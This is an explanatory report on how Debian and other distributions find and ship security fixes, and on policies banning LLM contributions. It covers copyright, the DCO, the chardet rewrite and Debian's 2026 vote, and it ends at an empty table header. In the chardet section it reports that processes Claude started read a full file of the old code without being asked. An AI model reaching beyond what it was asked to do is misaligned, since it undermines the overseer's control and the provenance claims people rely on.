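# Restricting AI in open-source distributions: what a ban costs and gains in security

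## How does a Linux distribution find, fix and ship security repairs?

A Linux distribution is a complete operating system that a project assembles from thousands of separately developed programs. Some distributions and other open-source projects refuse contributions written with large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and code and can read, write and analyse both. They have serious reasons, the main one being that nobody can establish where the output came from or who owns it. But such a rule binds only the project's own contributors, and other people, some friendly and some hostile, use the same models to search the same code for security flaws. Whether a distribution that restricts AI misses more flaws or repairs them more slowly depends on who does what between the discovery of a flaw and the arrival of a repair on a user's computer.

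Debian is one of the largest Linux distributions, and others, including Ubuntu, build on it. Debian (2025) counted 69,830 packages and about 1.46 billion lines of code in Debian 13 (trixie), released in August 2025. A package is a program, or part of one, in the form the distribution installs. The project had 1,045 developers with a vote in August 2026, when they rejected a ban on LLM contributions and adopted a statement titled "Responsible Use of Generative AI", according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). That is about 67 packages per voting developer, but the ratio is only a rough guide because one program often yields several packages and people without a vote also maintain packages.

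### Upstream projects and stable releases

Distributions write little of the software they ship. A program's upstream is the project that writes it. A maintainer is the person responsible for a program or for its package in a distribution. A Debian maintainer takes the upstream source code, adds the scripts that build and install it, sometimes patches the code, and uploads the result.

Upstream developers usually fix a flaw in their newest version and ask everyone to move to it. Debian's main product, however, is the stable release, a set of program versions that the project freezes and then changes as little as possible. According to Debian's security FAQ, users rely on the exact behaviour of a release, so any change can break someone's system. *Understanding Debian's security processes* (Brockmeier, 2025) reports an example from a talk by Samuel Henrique, a Debian developer. Suppose the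 current stable release contains version 4 of a program, the previous one contains version 3, and upstream fixes a flaw in version 5. Installing version 5 would remove the flaw but might disrupt people's work. Debian therefore looks for the smallest change that removes the flaw and rewrites it for versions 4 and 3. A fix rewritten for an older version is called a backport.

Debian 13 has full support until 9 August 2028 and reduced long-term support until 30 June 2030, according to Debian's release page. By then, many upstream developers will have long stopped working on the software versions it contains.

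### From flaw to installed repair

A repair for the stable release normally passes through nine steps.

1. Discovery. Anyone who can read or run the code may find a flaw: an upstream developer, a security researcher, a user, an attacker. Debian pays no bounties.
2. Report. The finder tells the upstream project or Debian's security team, privately or in a public bug tracker. In its disclosure policy, Debian encourages public reports even before a repair exists, unless publicity would clearly endanger users, because secrecy makes it hard to bring in the people who know the code. A private report usually comes under an embargo, a period in which everyone involved keeps the flaw secret so that they can prepare repairs.
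3. Triage. Security team members and outside volunteers decide whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and who must act. They work out which versions contain the faulty code, often by searching for the change that introduced it.
4. Upstream repair. The program's own developers correct their current version. Some do this as volunteers and some on a company's salary.
5. Backport. The package's Debian maintainer fits the repair to the older version in stable. If the maintainer can't or won't do so in time, the security team takes over, as Debian's security team explains on its own page.
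6. Review. The security team must approve every package that enters the security archive. Debian asks maintainers to proofread a patch at least three times and to check that it touches only the flaw.
7. Build. Debian's machines compile the package for each processor architecture that the release supports, seven in the case of Debian 13. For an urgent flaw the team may go ahead before the slower machines have finished.
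8. Advisory. A team member publishes a Debian Security Advisory (DSA), a signed email that describes the flaw and lists the repaired versions.
9. Installation. Users or administrators install the new package, by hand or through automatic updates, and restart the programs that use it.

At Debian, volunteers do most of the triage, backporting, review and advisory writing. Henrique works on security for Amazon's Linux distribution by day and contributes to Debian in his own time. Perez (2018), in *Debian Security Team presentation*, put the core of the security team at about ten people, of whom about five were really active. That figure is old, but it suggests how few people may be doing the review, where the team has kept the final decision for itself. Triage is more open, and Henrique offered to teach anyone who wanted to help.

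Triage largely means discarding CVEs, the public identifiers for individual known vulnerabilities, because most concern software or circumstances that have nothing to do with Debian. Slides from FOSDEM (2025), a free-software conference, report about 80 new CVEs a day in 2023. The worldwide total for 2024 was 40,274, or about 110 a day. By Henrique's count, Debian fixed 2,046 of that year's CVEs in its stable release, roughly one in twenty, and issued 255 advisories. Only 56 of the CVEs relevant to Debian appeared in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, although attackers may have used others unnoticed.

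Debian's guidance for maintainers sets out three outcomes for a flaw that does affect Debian. A serious flaw gets an advisory and an immediate update. A lesser one waits for the next point release, a bundle of corrections that comes out every two or three months. Some flaws are never fixed in stable, because the danger is marginal, Debian's configuration already blocks the attack, or the fix would change how the program behaves. Henrique gave the example of an upstream project that deals with a flaw by dropping support for a whole network protocol. Debian can rarely remove a feature like that in the middle of a release, so its team has to judge whether the flaw or the missing feature would be worse.

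### One flaw in May 2026

Debian issued an advisory for a flaw in Exim, the default mail server in Debian 13, eleven days after the flaw was privately reported. If a computer delivering mail signalled partway through a message that it was closing the encrypted connection, then sent one more byte unencrypted, Exim would write into memory it had already released. An attacker without an account on the server could use this to corrupt the program's memory and perhaps run their own code. Exim (2026) scored the flaw at 9.8 out of 10 for severity. It affected only copies of Exim built with the GnuTLS encryption library, including Debian's.

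Federico Kirschbaum of the security company XBOW reported the flaw privately to the Exim developers on 1 May. Jeremy Harris wrote a repair dated 2 May, though the project didn't acknowledge the report until 5 May, after Kirschbaum had asked again. Late on 7 May the developers alerted the distros list, a closed mailing list where distributions coordinate embargoes, and on the evening of 10 May they gave distributors access to the repair. Andreas Metzler had a backport to Debian's version 4.98.2 ready about 21 hours later. Debian's (2026) comparison of the old and new packages shows 169 added lines. The upstream patch file accounts for 161, and most of the rest is a changelog entry. Metzler's backport was close to a copy because the two versions of Exim differed little. Backports to older code can take much more rewriting, and the security team concedes that some are impossible.

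On 12 May at 14:00 UTC the Exim developers published version 4.99.3, and the flaw received its identifier, CVE-2026-45185. The same day, Bonaccorso (2026), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 6265-1] exim4 security update*, announced repaired packages for stable and for the release before it. His advisory listed four other Exim flaws but not the new one, which had only just received its identifier; Debian's *CVE-2026-45185* page now links it to the advisory. Debian had been saving the repairs for those four for a point release, so users got them a few days early with the urgent repair. The point release, which Debian (2026) published on 16 May, contained all five repairs.

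The embargo lasted 4.68 days from the message to the distros list, a little shorter than usual. Openwall (2026), which hosts the list, recorded 139 embargoed reports from January to October 2026, with a median of 6.73 days, and the list's rules allow two weeks at most. The embargo let Metzler finish his work before attackers could read about the flaw. It would have helped much less if an attacker had found the flaw independently in the meantime, and some maintainers now expect that to happen. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with an LLM as trivial for others to find, and to give up on embargoes for such reports. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that other maintainers facing similar floods of reports seemed to agree.

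If someone had attacked Exim servers through this flaw before 12 May, when users had no repair to install, the flaw would have been a zero-day. An attack after that date, on a server whose owner hadn't yet updated, would make it an N-day. N-days are easier for attackers in one respect, because the published patch shows them which lines were wrong. The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use a flaw before it is repaired on a user's machine. After publication, that window stayed open for another day or so on servers that update themselves every night, and it is still open on servers that nobody looks after. Henrique thought these neglected machines were a greater danger than zero-days.

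Users can also be exposed because their distribution has not yet shipped a finished repair. Linux developers fixed Copy Fail, a flaw that lets an ordinary user of a machine take control of it, in the main kernel source on 1 April 2026. The flaw became public on 29 April, together with a working exploit. A day later, CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026) warned that no distribution had yet shipped a fixed kernel. Users were still waiting for their distributions to backport the four-week-old repair and release it.

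### Repairs that nobody else will make

Most of the software in Debian was not written for Debian, so other distributions share most of its flaws and can use the same upstream fixes. It is mainly people outside Debian who find these flaws and write the first fixes, so a rule about Debian's own contributors has little effect on that work. Debian triages the flaws and adapts, checks and ships the fixes.

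The rest is native code, which is software, packaging scripts and patches that the distribution wrote itself and that have no upstream. An example is dpkg, the tool that installs Debian's packages. Debian (2026) issued a security update for dpkg to users of an older release in July 2026. It was one of 52 announcements on the long-term support list that month, nearly all of which concerned programs from elsewhere, such as Chromium, Samba and the Linux kernel. Native code is a small part of the work, but Debian can't count on anyone else to repair it.

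The best-known case is a flaw in Debian's version of OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. Weimer (2008), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 1571-1] New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, announced on 13 May 2008 that Luciano Bello had discovered it. OpenSSL creates secret keys from random numbers, and a key is only as hard to guess as those numbers are. In 2006 a Debian maintainer had removed code that a memory-checking tool flagged, but that code fed unpredictable data into the random number generator. Without that data, almost the only thing that varied from one key to the next was the number the operating system assigned to the running program, normally one of 32,768. An attacker could compute every possible key of a given type in advance and try them all.

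Debian shipped the altered library for about twenty months. Even after it was replaced, people still had to find and replace every weak key they had made with it. According to the Debian Wiki, passwords sent over connections set up with such keys might also be compromised. The bug report for Ubuntu, Launchpad's *[CVE-2008-0166] Predictable random number generator in openssl*, notes that systems not based on Debian were at risk only if someone had copied weak keys onto them. OpenSSL's official source code did not contain the fault, so its developers had nothing to correct, and a search of that code alone would not have found the problem.

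A milder case came up in March 2026. Many distributions add a patch to OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, so that it works with an organisation's central login system. Jeremy Brown found a flaw in the patch, and *DEBIAN-CVE-2026-3497* (OSV, 2026) confirms that upstream OpenSSH did not have it. The distributions could share the discovery but only part of the remaining work. In *OpenSSH GSSAPI keyex patch issue*, Deslauriers (2026) published the repair he had used for Ubuntu, but cautioned that quite a few versions of the patch were in circulation and that the severity varied with the options used to compile them. Salvatore Bonaccorso passed the problem on to Debian's OpenSSH maintainers. He thought an advisory seemed warranted, but wrote that the security team had not yet investigated how serious the flaw was in Debian. Debian later said a remote attacker could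 use the flaw to crash the service, and possibly to run code, on machines where the administrator had switched on a setting that is off by default.

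## Why do contributors want to keep AI output out?

Andreas Metzler could put the Exim repair into Debian because the people who wrote Exim had given everyone permission to copy and change it. Copyright law otherwise forbids both, and it applies as soon as someone writes the code. A free software licence gives this permission in advance, with conditions. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL and the less strict LGPL, also require anyone who distributes a changed version to offer it on the same terms.

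Debian uses the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG) to decide whether a licence is free enough for its main archive. Among other things, the licence must let people change the program, pass it on and use it for any purpose. But a licence is valid only if the person who granted it had the right to do so. If a programmer pastes in code that belongs to an employer, the licence notice at the top of the file does not cover that code, and every distribution that ships it is copying it without permission. Projects therefore care about provenance, the record of who made a contribution, from what material and under what licence.

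### What a contributor certifies

Many projects have contributors vouch for provenance through the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* describes it as a short certification that each developer makes when contributing code. The developer adds a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives a name and an email address. QEMU's *Code provenance*, the contribution rules of a program that emulates one computer on another, reproduces the full text. Whoever signs certifies that at least one of these statements is true:

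- (a) They created the contribution, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- (b) They based it on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, which allows them to submit it with changes.
- (c) Someone else who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave it to them, and they have not modified it.

They also agree, in clause (d), that the project may keep a public record of the contribution and the signature indefinitely.

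When a contributor submits a function written by an LLM, clause (c) of the Developer Certificate of Origin doesn't apply, because no person certified the function before handing it over. Clause (b) requires some knowledge of the earlier work and its licence, which the contributor usually lacks. Clause (a) requires the contributor to have created at least part of the submission and to have the right to submit all of it. The contributor may meet the first condition, but can't easily rule out that some of the code belongs to someone else.

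QEMU's maintainers decline any patch that they believe contains AI output because, they write, it is unclear how anyone could comply with clauses (b) or (c) of the Developer's Certificate of Origin for the output of today's tools. They add that training a model only on open-source code would not solve the problem, because that code comes under many licences and some are incompatible with QEMU's.

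Red Hat, a company that sells a Linux distribution, reads the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) less strictly. Its lawyers and engineers have long recommended the DCO, and the company argues that nobody ever took it to require that every line be the developer's own creation. Programmers routinely sign off on boilerplate that no one could own. On this reading, signing means the contributor has taken reasonable care and accepts responsibility. Red Hat also points out that companies worried for years about human contributors slipping in other people's code, and that those fears proved unfounded.

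The Linux kernel developers adopted a similar position. The rules they merged in April 2026, as quoted by asadani (2026), forbid AI agents from adding the sign-off line because "only humans can legally certify" the DCO. A person must review the code and sign off on it. According to Adventures in Nodeland's *The DCO Debate* (2026), the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, reached much the same conclusion.

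Requiring a named person to accept responsibility gives the project someone to question and, if necessary, exclude, but it doesn't remove the separate risk that this person doesn't know where the code came from. People generally remember copying code from a website, but a contributor who accepts a model's suggestion may have no reason to suspect that it was copied. Dishonest or careless people could already submit copied code, so the risk is not entirely new, but honest contributors can now do so unknowingly.

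Whether a contributor can sign off on AI output in good conscience depends on whether anyone owns it, whether it contains other people's code, and whether the tool's terms restrict its use.

### Who owns the output?

In the United States, the person who typed the prompt usually doesn't own the copyright in AI output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) states that copyright protects AI output only where a human author determined enough of its expressive elements. A person can meet that test by creatively arranging or modifying the output, but not by merely supplying prompts. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn’t Constitute Authorship* (2025) quotes the Office's explanation that prompts alone give users too little control over the result. The Office limited that finding to the technology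 generally available at the time. It also confirmed that a larger human work keeps its protection even if it includes some AI-generated material.

Code that nobody owns hardly threatens the freedoms that the DFSG protect, because anyone may copy, change and ship it. It is a problem for copyleft projects, though, because an author can enforce the GPL only over copyrighted code. If a model wrote most of a program, a company might be able to take those parts, improve them and keep the improvements secret.

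Red Hat notes that ordinary source files already mix material protected by copyright with material that isn't, and that a licence applies only to the protected part. It considers a file or repository generated entirely by a model a harder case. For these, it suggests a licence that gives up nearly all rights, such as the Unlicense, until people have added enough of their own work.

Copyright is hardly an issue for many security repairs because they are so small. Adding a missing length check may take two lines, and QEMU's own rules don't require a sign-off from a secondary author whose contribution is too trivial for copyright. Some repairs are larger, such as the Exim patch.

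### Does the output contain someone else's code?

Copied code is the more serious worry, because a project that ships it may be infringing the rights of an author it has never heard of. Courts have dealt with several related questions: whether companies may train models on protected works, whether a trained model is itself a copy of them, and whether a tool that leaves out authors' names breaks the law. A maintainer can't conclude from any of the answers that a particular patch is safe.

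A federal judge in California held that Meta's use of copyrighted works to train its AI model was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without consent. The thirteen authors who sued have asked for permission to appeal and point to differing rulings on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Even if they lose, the ruling would not make every passage the model produces lawful to publish.

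European law makes an exception for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. Rightholders can opt out. In a February 2026 thread on Debian's voting list, *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, Thorsten Glaser (2026) used this definition to argue that the exception allows people to train a model for analysis but not to produce new material with it. In Glaser's view, producing new material would need either an explicit licence or training data in the public domain.

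The EU's highest court has not settled the matter. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, delivered an opinion in its first case on generative AI. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, had sued Google over the use of its news articles in the Gemini chatbot. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he recommended that the judges decline to answer the two questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, still discussed training. In his view, it involves reproducing protected works, and he examined whether the data-mining exception covers those reproductions. He warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters were provisional. The main part of his advice concerns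 chatbots that fetch news articles while answering a question, so it has little to do with patches.

A German court went further on memorisation, in which a model retains a work closely enough to reproduce it. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case over nine song lyrics brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. The court held that copyright law does not permit storing protected content in a model's parameters or reproducing it in output, according to the law firm CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*. It also ordered OpenAI to pay damages and disclose its revenue from the reproductions, but the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reported that the first-instance judgment was not yet final and that OpenAI would very likely appeal. Song lyrics are also a favourable case for a claimant because they are short, famous and wholly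 expressive, whereas the form of much code is dictated by its function.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can easily get the work out of it. They call this outcome unsatisfying but likely. They count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, and Lemley has represented defendants in some of them.

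The ruling closest to a maintainer's problem came on 16 September 2026. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code from GitHub. Their complaint included examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim", without the names and notices that the licences require. They relied on an American statute that forbids removing such notices. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) wrote for a panel of the federal appeals court in California that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of harm, but that the statute did not apply. On the facts they alleged, Copilot created new works that had never contained the notices, rather than stripping them from an existing copy.

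The toolmakers defeated one claim. The lawsuit also includes two breach-of-contract claims, which were not part of the appeal, but no claim for ordinary copyright infringement. So the court did not need to decide whether someone who ships a near-verbatim passage from Copilot infringes the original author's copyright.

How often copying happens in normal use also matters to maintainers. Red Hat accepts that models can emit sizeable excerpts of their training data. It says that the substantiated cases after Copilot's release typically involved people deliberately coaxing the tool to reproduce known code, and that it has since seen no credible evidence of systematic copying by widely used tools. But Red Hat gives no rate, and it acknowledges a commercial interest in the success of AI. It also advises developers to turn on features that flag suggestions matching existing open-source code. These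 features can catch a long passage copied word for word, but they are much less useful when a model has kept a program's structure and changed the wording.

### The chardet rewrite

A dispute in 2026 showed how hard that second kind of copying is to judge, even with an unusually complete record. Chardet is a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 under the LGPL, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. It gets more than 130 million downloads a month. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding it to the standard library, but the LGPL was an obstacle.

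In early 2026 Blanchard had Claude, Anthropic's LLM, write a replacement for chardet in five days. He released it under the same name, as version 7.0.0, but with the MIT licence. Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. Corbet (2026) reports in *The relicensing of chardet* that Pilgrim argued it was irrelevant to call the new version a complete rewrite, because its makers had had ample exposure to the original code.

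Programmers who want to replace a protected program safely use a clean room. One team reads the old code and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the specification. Blanchard concedes that his process only approximated this. He had worked on chardet's old code for over a decade, and Claude had seen it in training. When he asked Claude to describe chardet from memory, it explained the general design in detail but got the class hierarchy wrong, left out several components and invented names for things that have none in the source. He concluded that Claude knew the architecture well but could not reliably reproduce the code. However, he tested only one model on one very popular library, and he asked for a description rather than the code.

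The model also read some of the old code during the work. In March, Blanchard said he had started in an empty repository with no access to the old source. He later reviewed the transcripts and published every exposure to the old code that he found. He had pointed Claude to three older files, nearly all of which he had written himself. Two days after Claude finished the detection engine, processes it had started also read a 567-line file in full, which he had not asked for. The version-control record attributes 510 of those lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim. Without the transcripts, nobody could have corrected his first account, and few contributors keep such logs.

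Blanchard then compared versions using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names. The average similarity between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 was 0.04%, whereas most pairs of neighbouring older versions scored above 80%. The average can be misleading, because 6.0.0 was an ordinary successor to 5.2.0 with much the same design, yet the two scored only 3.30%. This was probably because 6.0.0 contained some 250,000 more lines of generated data. JPlag's maximum score, which was 80.05% for that pair but only 1.30% for 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, also supports Blanchard's case.

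Corbet doubts that any such score can settle the matter. If an LLM translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, a detector would find little in common, yet most people would still call the result a derived work. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, who saw no basis for requiring 7.0.0 to keep the old licence. As far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected expression that survived from the earlier versions. Fontana's argument seems stronger on the evidence so far, but it depends on comparing the new code with the old, which was possible because the old code was public and people knew where to look. A reviewer who receives an AI-written patch doesn't know which of millions of programs to compare it with.

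Banning AI from their own work doesn't keep distributions out of disputes like the one over chardet 7.0.0. A distribution that refused that release would have to stay on an older version and eventually write the security fixes for it.

### What the tool's terms allow

A contributor may also have agreed to restrictions when signing up for an AI service. If the terms forbade some uses of the output, a contributor who submitted it might break a contract without infringing anyone's copyright. A restriction that carried over to users would also conflict with the DFSG. One of the losing proposals on Debian's 2026 ballot told contributors to check that their tool's terms did not restrict distribution, modification or use of the output. The developers of RTEMS, an operating system for embedded devices, already ask contributors to confirm that no tool claims copyright in the output, according to *Adopt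 a Developer Certificate of Origin and an AI disclosure tag*. The same proposal notes that a project's source tree does not record what the contributor declared, so nobody can recover it later.

A tool's terms are the easiest of the legal problems to solve, because a contributor can read them or choose another tool. Lucas Nussbaum, who proposed the conditions on Debian's ballot, described a range of options in the February thread. The most closed is a proprietary program that sends requests to a commercial provider's closed model. For the most open, Nussbaum (2026) suggested that an open-source program could use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. He gave Mistral's Vibe and Devstral 2 as an example. This would reduce a contributor's dependence on a company and its terms, but it would not reveal whose code the model was trained on. Nussbaum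 doubted that the distinction would help in a general resolution, Debian's form of binding vote.

### Objections that are not about the law

Many Debian developers would object to AI output even if every legal doubt disappeared. The ban's supporters, led by Matthias Geiger, complained about quality as well as copyright. Because packaging conventions have changed over Debian's long history, they predicted that a model would mix old and new ones, producing files that do not work and made-up copyright notices. An experienced packager might notice the errors, but a beginner would not, and someone else would have to fix them.

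Better models can resolve much of this concern. Chardet 7.0.0 was 41 times as fast as its predecessor and more accurate on the project's tests, though the person directing the work had maintained the library for more than twelve years. Humans also make packaging mistakes, so the text Debian adopted holds all contributions to the same standard, whatever tool produced them. Security flaws in AI-written code are a separate issue that needs its own evidence.

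Better models help reviewers less than they help the people submitting patches. Gard Spreemann's proposal, "Debian is created by humans", described an imbalance in which one person saves time by generating material and others spend theirs checking it. If a model makes half as many mistakes but lets people submit four times as many patches, reviewers have more work. In Debian's security process, the extra work would fall on a small team that approves every package. A more capable model could help reviewers too, but only if they trusted it enough to read less themselves.

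Debian replaces tired volunteers with people who learned the work by doing small jobs and having someone correct their mistakes. Geiger and his supporters feared that beginners who depend on an LLM would never understand packaging well enough to take over. This concern may grow as models improve, because a better tool gives beginners less reason to learn what it does. Supporters of AI reply that volunteers have little time and can spend more of it on judgement and review if a tool does the routine work, but that helps people who already have the judgement. Neither side offered data on what happens to beginners.

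Other objections concern the companies that make the models. Geiger's proposal described the constant traffic from programs that collect training data as a permanent denial-of-service attack on Debian's public websites. Parts of Debian's infrastructure had become unreachable, and administrators had to add browser checks that inconvenience ordinary visitors. Ian Jackson's proposal also cited the exploitation of authors, harm to users' mental health and a distorted hardware market. Holger Levsen's proposal called the climate damage from LLM use a "deal-breaker".

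In the post *Programming and GR 2026 002*, a Debian contributor explaining how he decided to vote accepts most of these complaints but denies that they apply to LLMs as such. A company could collect data politely, respect licences and use less energy. He therefore disliked any rule that assumed present conditions would last, and was closest to Levsen's text, which condemned the use of LLMs without forbidding it. These improvements depend more on how companies behave than on how capable their models are, so a model that writes flawless patches might still have required more energy and scraping than its predecessor.

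A ban in Debian also probably wouldn't do much about any of this. The crawlers would keep coming, and a thousand volunteers account for very little of the world's electricity. Levsen anticipated the objection that other activities are worse, and answered that if others won't stop, there is all the more reason to make up for it. The argument concerns what people should refuse to take part in, so Debian's small share does not refute it.

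Many developers evidently disliked generative AI but did not want to ban it. In the August vote, 144 developers ranked Geiger's ban above "none of the above" and 257 ranked it below. Levsen's climate statement won a majority by the same measure, 225 to 176, as did a text by Tobias Frost that encouraged contributors to avoid generative AI where practical, 276 to 133.

### Forbid it now and relax later?

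In the February thread, Jonathan Dowland (2026) gave a reason for caution that does not depend on how the lawsuits end. He wrote that some people may regard the risks of accepting AI output as unknown, and that Debian might want to avoid a "fruit of the poisoned tree" problem, in which one tainted source taints everything derived from it. It may be safer to forbid some uses now and relax the rule later than to allow them now and forbid them later.

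A ban on AI output is easier to reverse than a decision to accept it. If a project bans AI output and the courts later find no legal problem with it, the project has lost some years of help. If the project accepts AI output and a court does find a problem, someone has to find and replace the affected code, along with later work that depends on it. Finding that code would be difficult in Debian, because the adopted statement encourages contributors to disclose their use of AI but does not require it. Nussbaum's proposal, which called for disclosure of significant AI assistance, lost to the adopted text by 203 votes to 148.

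The argument is weaker in Debian's case because some of the largest upstream projects already accept AI-assisted work. When Glaser proposed that anything made with a model could be at most as free as the model itself, Ansgar (2026) replied that this rule would exclude the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter, LLVM (a collection of compiler tools) and everything that depends on them. Geiger's ban avoided that result by exempting upstream software, but it would have kept AI output out of Debian's own packaging and tools while the project still shipped such material in its kernel. If a court ruled against AI-generated code, Debian would have to deal with the kernel first.

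The ban would also have been hard to relax. Geiger wanted to write it into the Social Contract, Debian's founding statement of principles, which the project can change only by a three-to-one majority. The ban could therefore have stayed in force even if almost three-quarters of voters wanted to relax it.

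## What do the restrictions forbid, and do they reach security work?

Under Geiger's ban, a Debian maintainer could not have used an LLM to adapt a security fix, but Debian could still have shipped a fix that an upstream developer wrote with the same model. Other projects set different limits, and a single word can determine whether a rule applies to security work.

Suppose a volunteer asks a model to read a program written by her distribution's own developers, and the model points to a missing length check. She confirms the flaw, reports it and writes a fix. A colleague adapts the fix for the stable release, and someone on the security team reviews it. A model could help with any of these five jobs: searching for flaws, writing the report, writing the fix, backporting it and reviewing it.

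### Seven restrictions in force

*Which Linux distros have banned AI code?* (Gloor, 2026) quotes the rules of eleven operating systems that try to keep out AI-written code. Gloor published the list in September, later added Pop!_OS, and confirmed on 30 November that the list was accurate.

Gentoo, whose users usually compile their programs themselves, has one of the broadest rules. It forbids any content created "with the assistance of" AI tools that process natural language. Nura, a system for phones and tablets formerly called postmarketOS, bans contributions "fully or in part created by generative AI". The developers of secureblue, a distribution for security-conscious users, refuse AI-generated code and content "of any kind".

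Pop!_OS forbids contributors from putting LLM output into issues, which are reports and requests on the project's website, or into pull requests, which are proposed changes. The ban covers code, comments and descriptions. Chimera Linux bars contributors "found using LLMs" from contributing again.

NetBSD, an operating system with its own kernel, restricts AI use only in code. Its developers presume that code from an LLM is "tainted", and nobody may commit it without prior written approval from core, the group that leads the project. QEMU refuses AI-written patches, and its rule also covers only code.

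The table shows how this wording applies to the five jobs. "Not covered" means the quoted rule does not apply to the job, and "unclear" means a reasonable reader could interpret the rule either way. Projects may state exceptions elsewhere in their policies.

| Project | Searching for flaws | Writing the report | Writing the repair | Backporting | Reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Written comments forbidden; private analysis unclear |
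| NetBSD | Not covered | Not covered | Needs approval | Needs approval | Not covered |
| QEMU | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Nura | Not covered | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Chimera Linux | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Pop!_OS | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Written comments forbidden; private analysis not covered |
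| secureblue | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Written comments forbidden; private analysis not covered |

No project on this list clearly forbids contributors from using a model to search for flaws. Gentoo's rule leaves some doubt because of the word "assistance". If a model shows the volunteer the missing length check and she writes the repair by hand, a strict reader could say that the model assisted in creating the repair, while a more lenient reader would say that it helped her find the flaw and the repair is her own work. The difference is slight for a two-line repair, because most programmers who know where the check is missing would write much the same two lines.

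Chimera Linux's rule penalises the use of LLMs without saying for what purpose, so read literally it covers private analysis. It also gives contributors a reason to hide their LLM use, since they are penalised if the project finds out. That could deprive maintainers of useful information. A maintainer who, like Jeremy Stanley, is tempted to drop embargoes for flaws found with an LLM needs to know whether the finder used one.

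A ban on AI-written reports probably hardly hinders someone who finds a flaw and reports it carefully. She can describe the flaw in her own words, and a maintainer who has read a forbidden report still knows about the flaw. The ban is a bigger obstacle for someone who runs an automated system that finds flaws and files the reports itself, and for people who don't write English well and rely on a model to translate.

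All seven restrictions apply to writing fixes, but they matter more for projects that write more of their own code. QEMU is an upstream project, so its contributors write the original fix for a flaw in QEMU, and every distribution that packages the program waits for it. NetBSD's developers maintain their own kernel, whereas a Linux distribution can take kernel fixes from the Linux developers. NetBSD's leaders can approve an AI-written fix, though, if they need one urgently.

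The Linux distributions in the table import most of their software. Gloor warns readers who want to avoid AI altogether that Linux itself is "not AI-free". Pop!_OS builds on Ubuntu and secureblue on Fedora, so both also inherit much of the backporting those larger distributions have done. Their bans mainly affect their own programs and any software they adapt themselves.

Gentoo users can start their system with OpenRC, whose developers ban LLM contributions, or with systemd, whose developers do not. Those who choose systemd may receive AI-written fixes to one of the most important programs on their machine, even though Gentoo forbids its own contributors to write fixes with AI.

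### How Debian came to vote

Debian's developers had discussed a ban before 2026 without adopting one. According to LWN's *Debian dismisses AI-contributions policy*, Tiago Bortoletto Vaz raised the subject because he feared that AI-generated material was already harming parts of the project or soon would. He pointed to Gentoo's policy and agreed with Michał Górny's objections to AI tools, which concerned copyright, quality and ethics. Ansgar Burchardt answered that generative AI was "just another tool". He noted that Debian does not ban Tor, an anonymity network, because some people use it unlawfully, or human contributions because some are bad. Charles Plessy expected to vote against AI contributions if the question came to a general resolution.

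In February 2026, Lucas Nussbaum posted *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, a draft resolution that would have allowed AI-assisted contributions under seven conditions. He based parts of it on guidance from the Linux Foundation and on the rules of Fedora and Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. One of the AI tools he used to improve the draft suggested the seventh condition, which would have forbidden contributors to use generative AI on embargoed security reports and other confidential material.

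Nussbaum planned to collect comments for a couple of days before formally submitting the draft, but Debian did not vote until August. By the end of February, 29 people had sent 67 messages on the subject to Debian's voting list (Debian, 2026). Four of them (Nussbaum, Pierre-Elliott Bécue, Marc Haber and Holger Levsen) later wrote texts for the ballot.

Matthias Geiger, with Jesse Rhodes, then submitted "Ban LLM contributions from Debian" on 22 July (Linuxiac, *Debian Developers Debate Ban on AI-Assisted Contributions*, 2026). Geiger's text drew on Gentoo's policy, among others. Formal discussion began the next day and was extended to 13 August. By then, other developers had added seven rival proposals to the ballot.

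### The eight options

The texts ranged from Geiger's ban to conditional permission. Some covered the finished contribution, others covered messages between people, and two mainly expressed disapproval. The table below shows how the texts that Debian published would apply to the same five jobs. "Discouraged" means that contributors could still have used a model.

| Option and proposer | Searching for flaws | Writing the report | Writing the repair | Backporting | Reviewing |
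|---|---|---|---|---|---|
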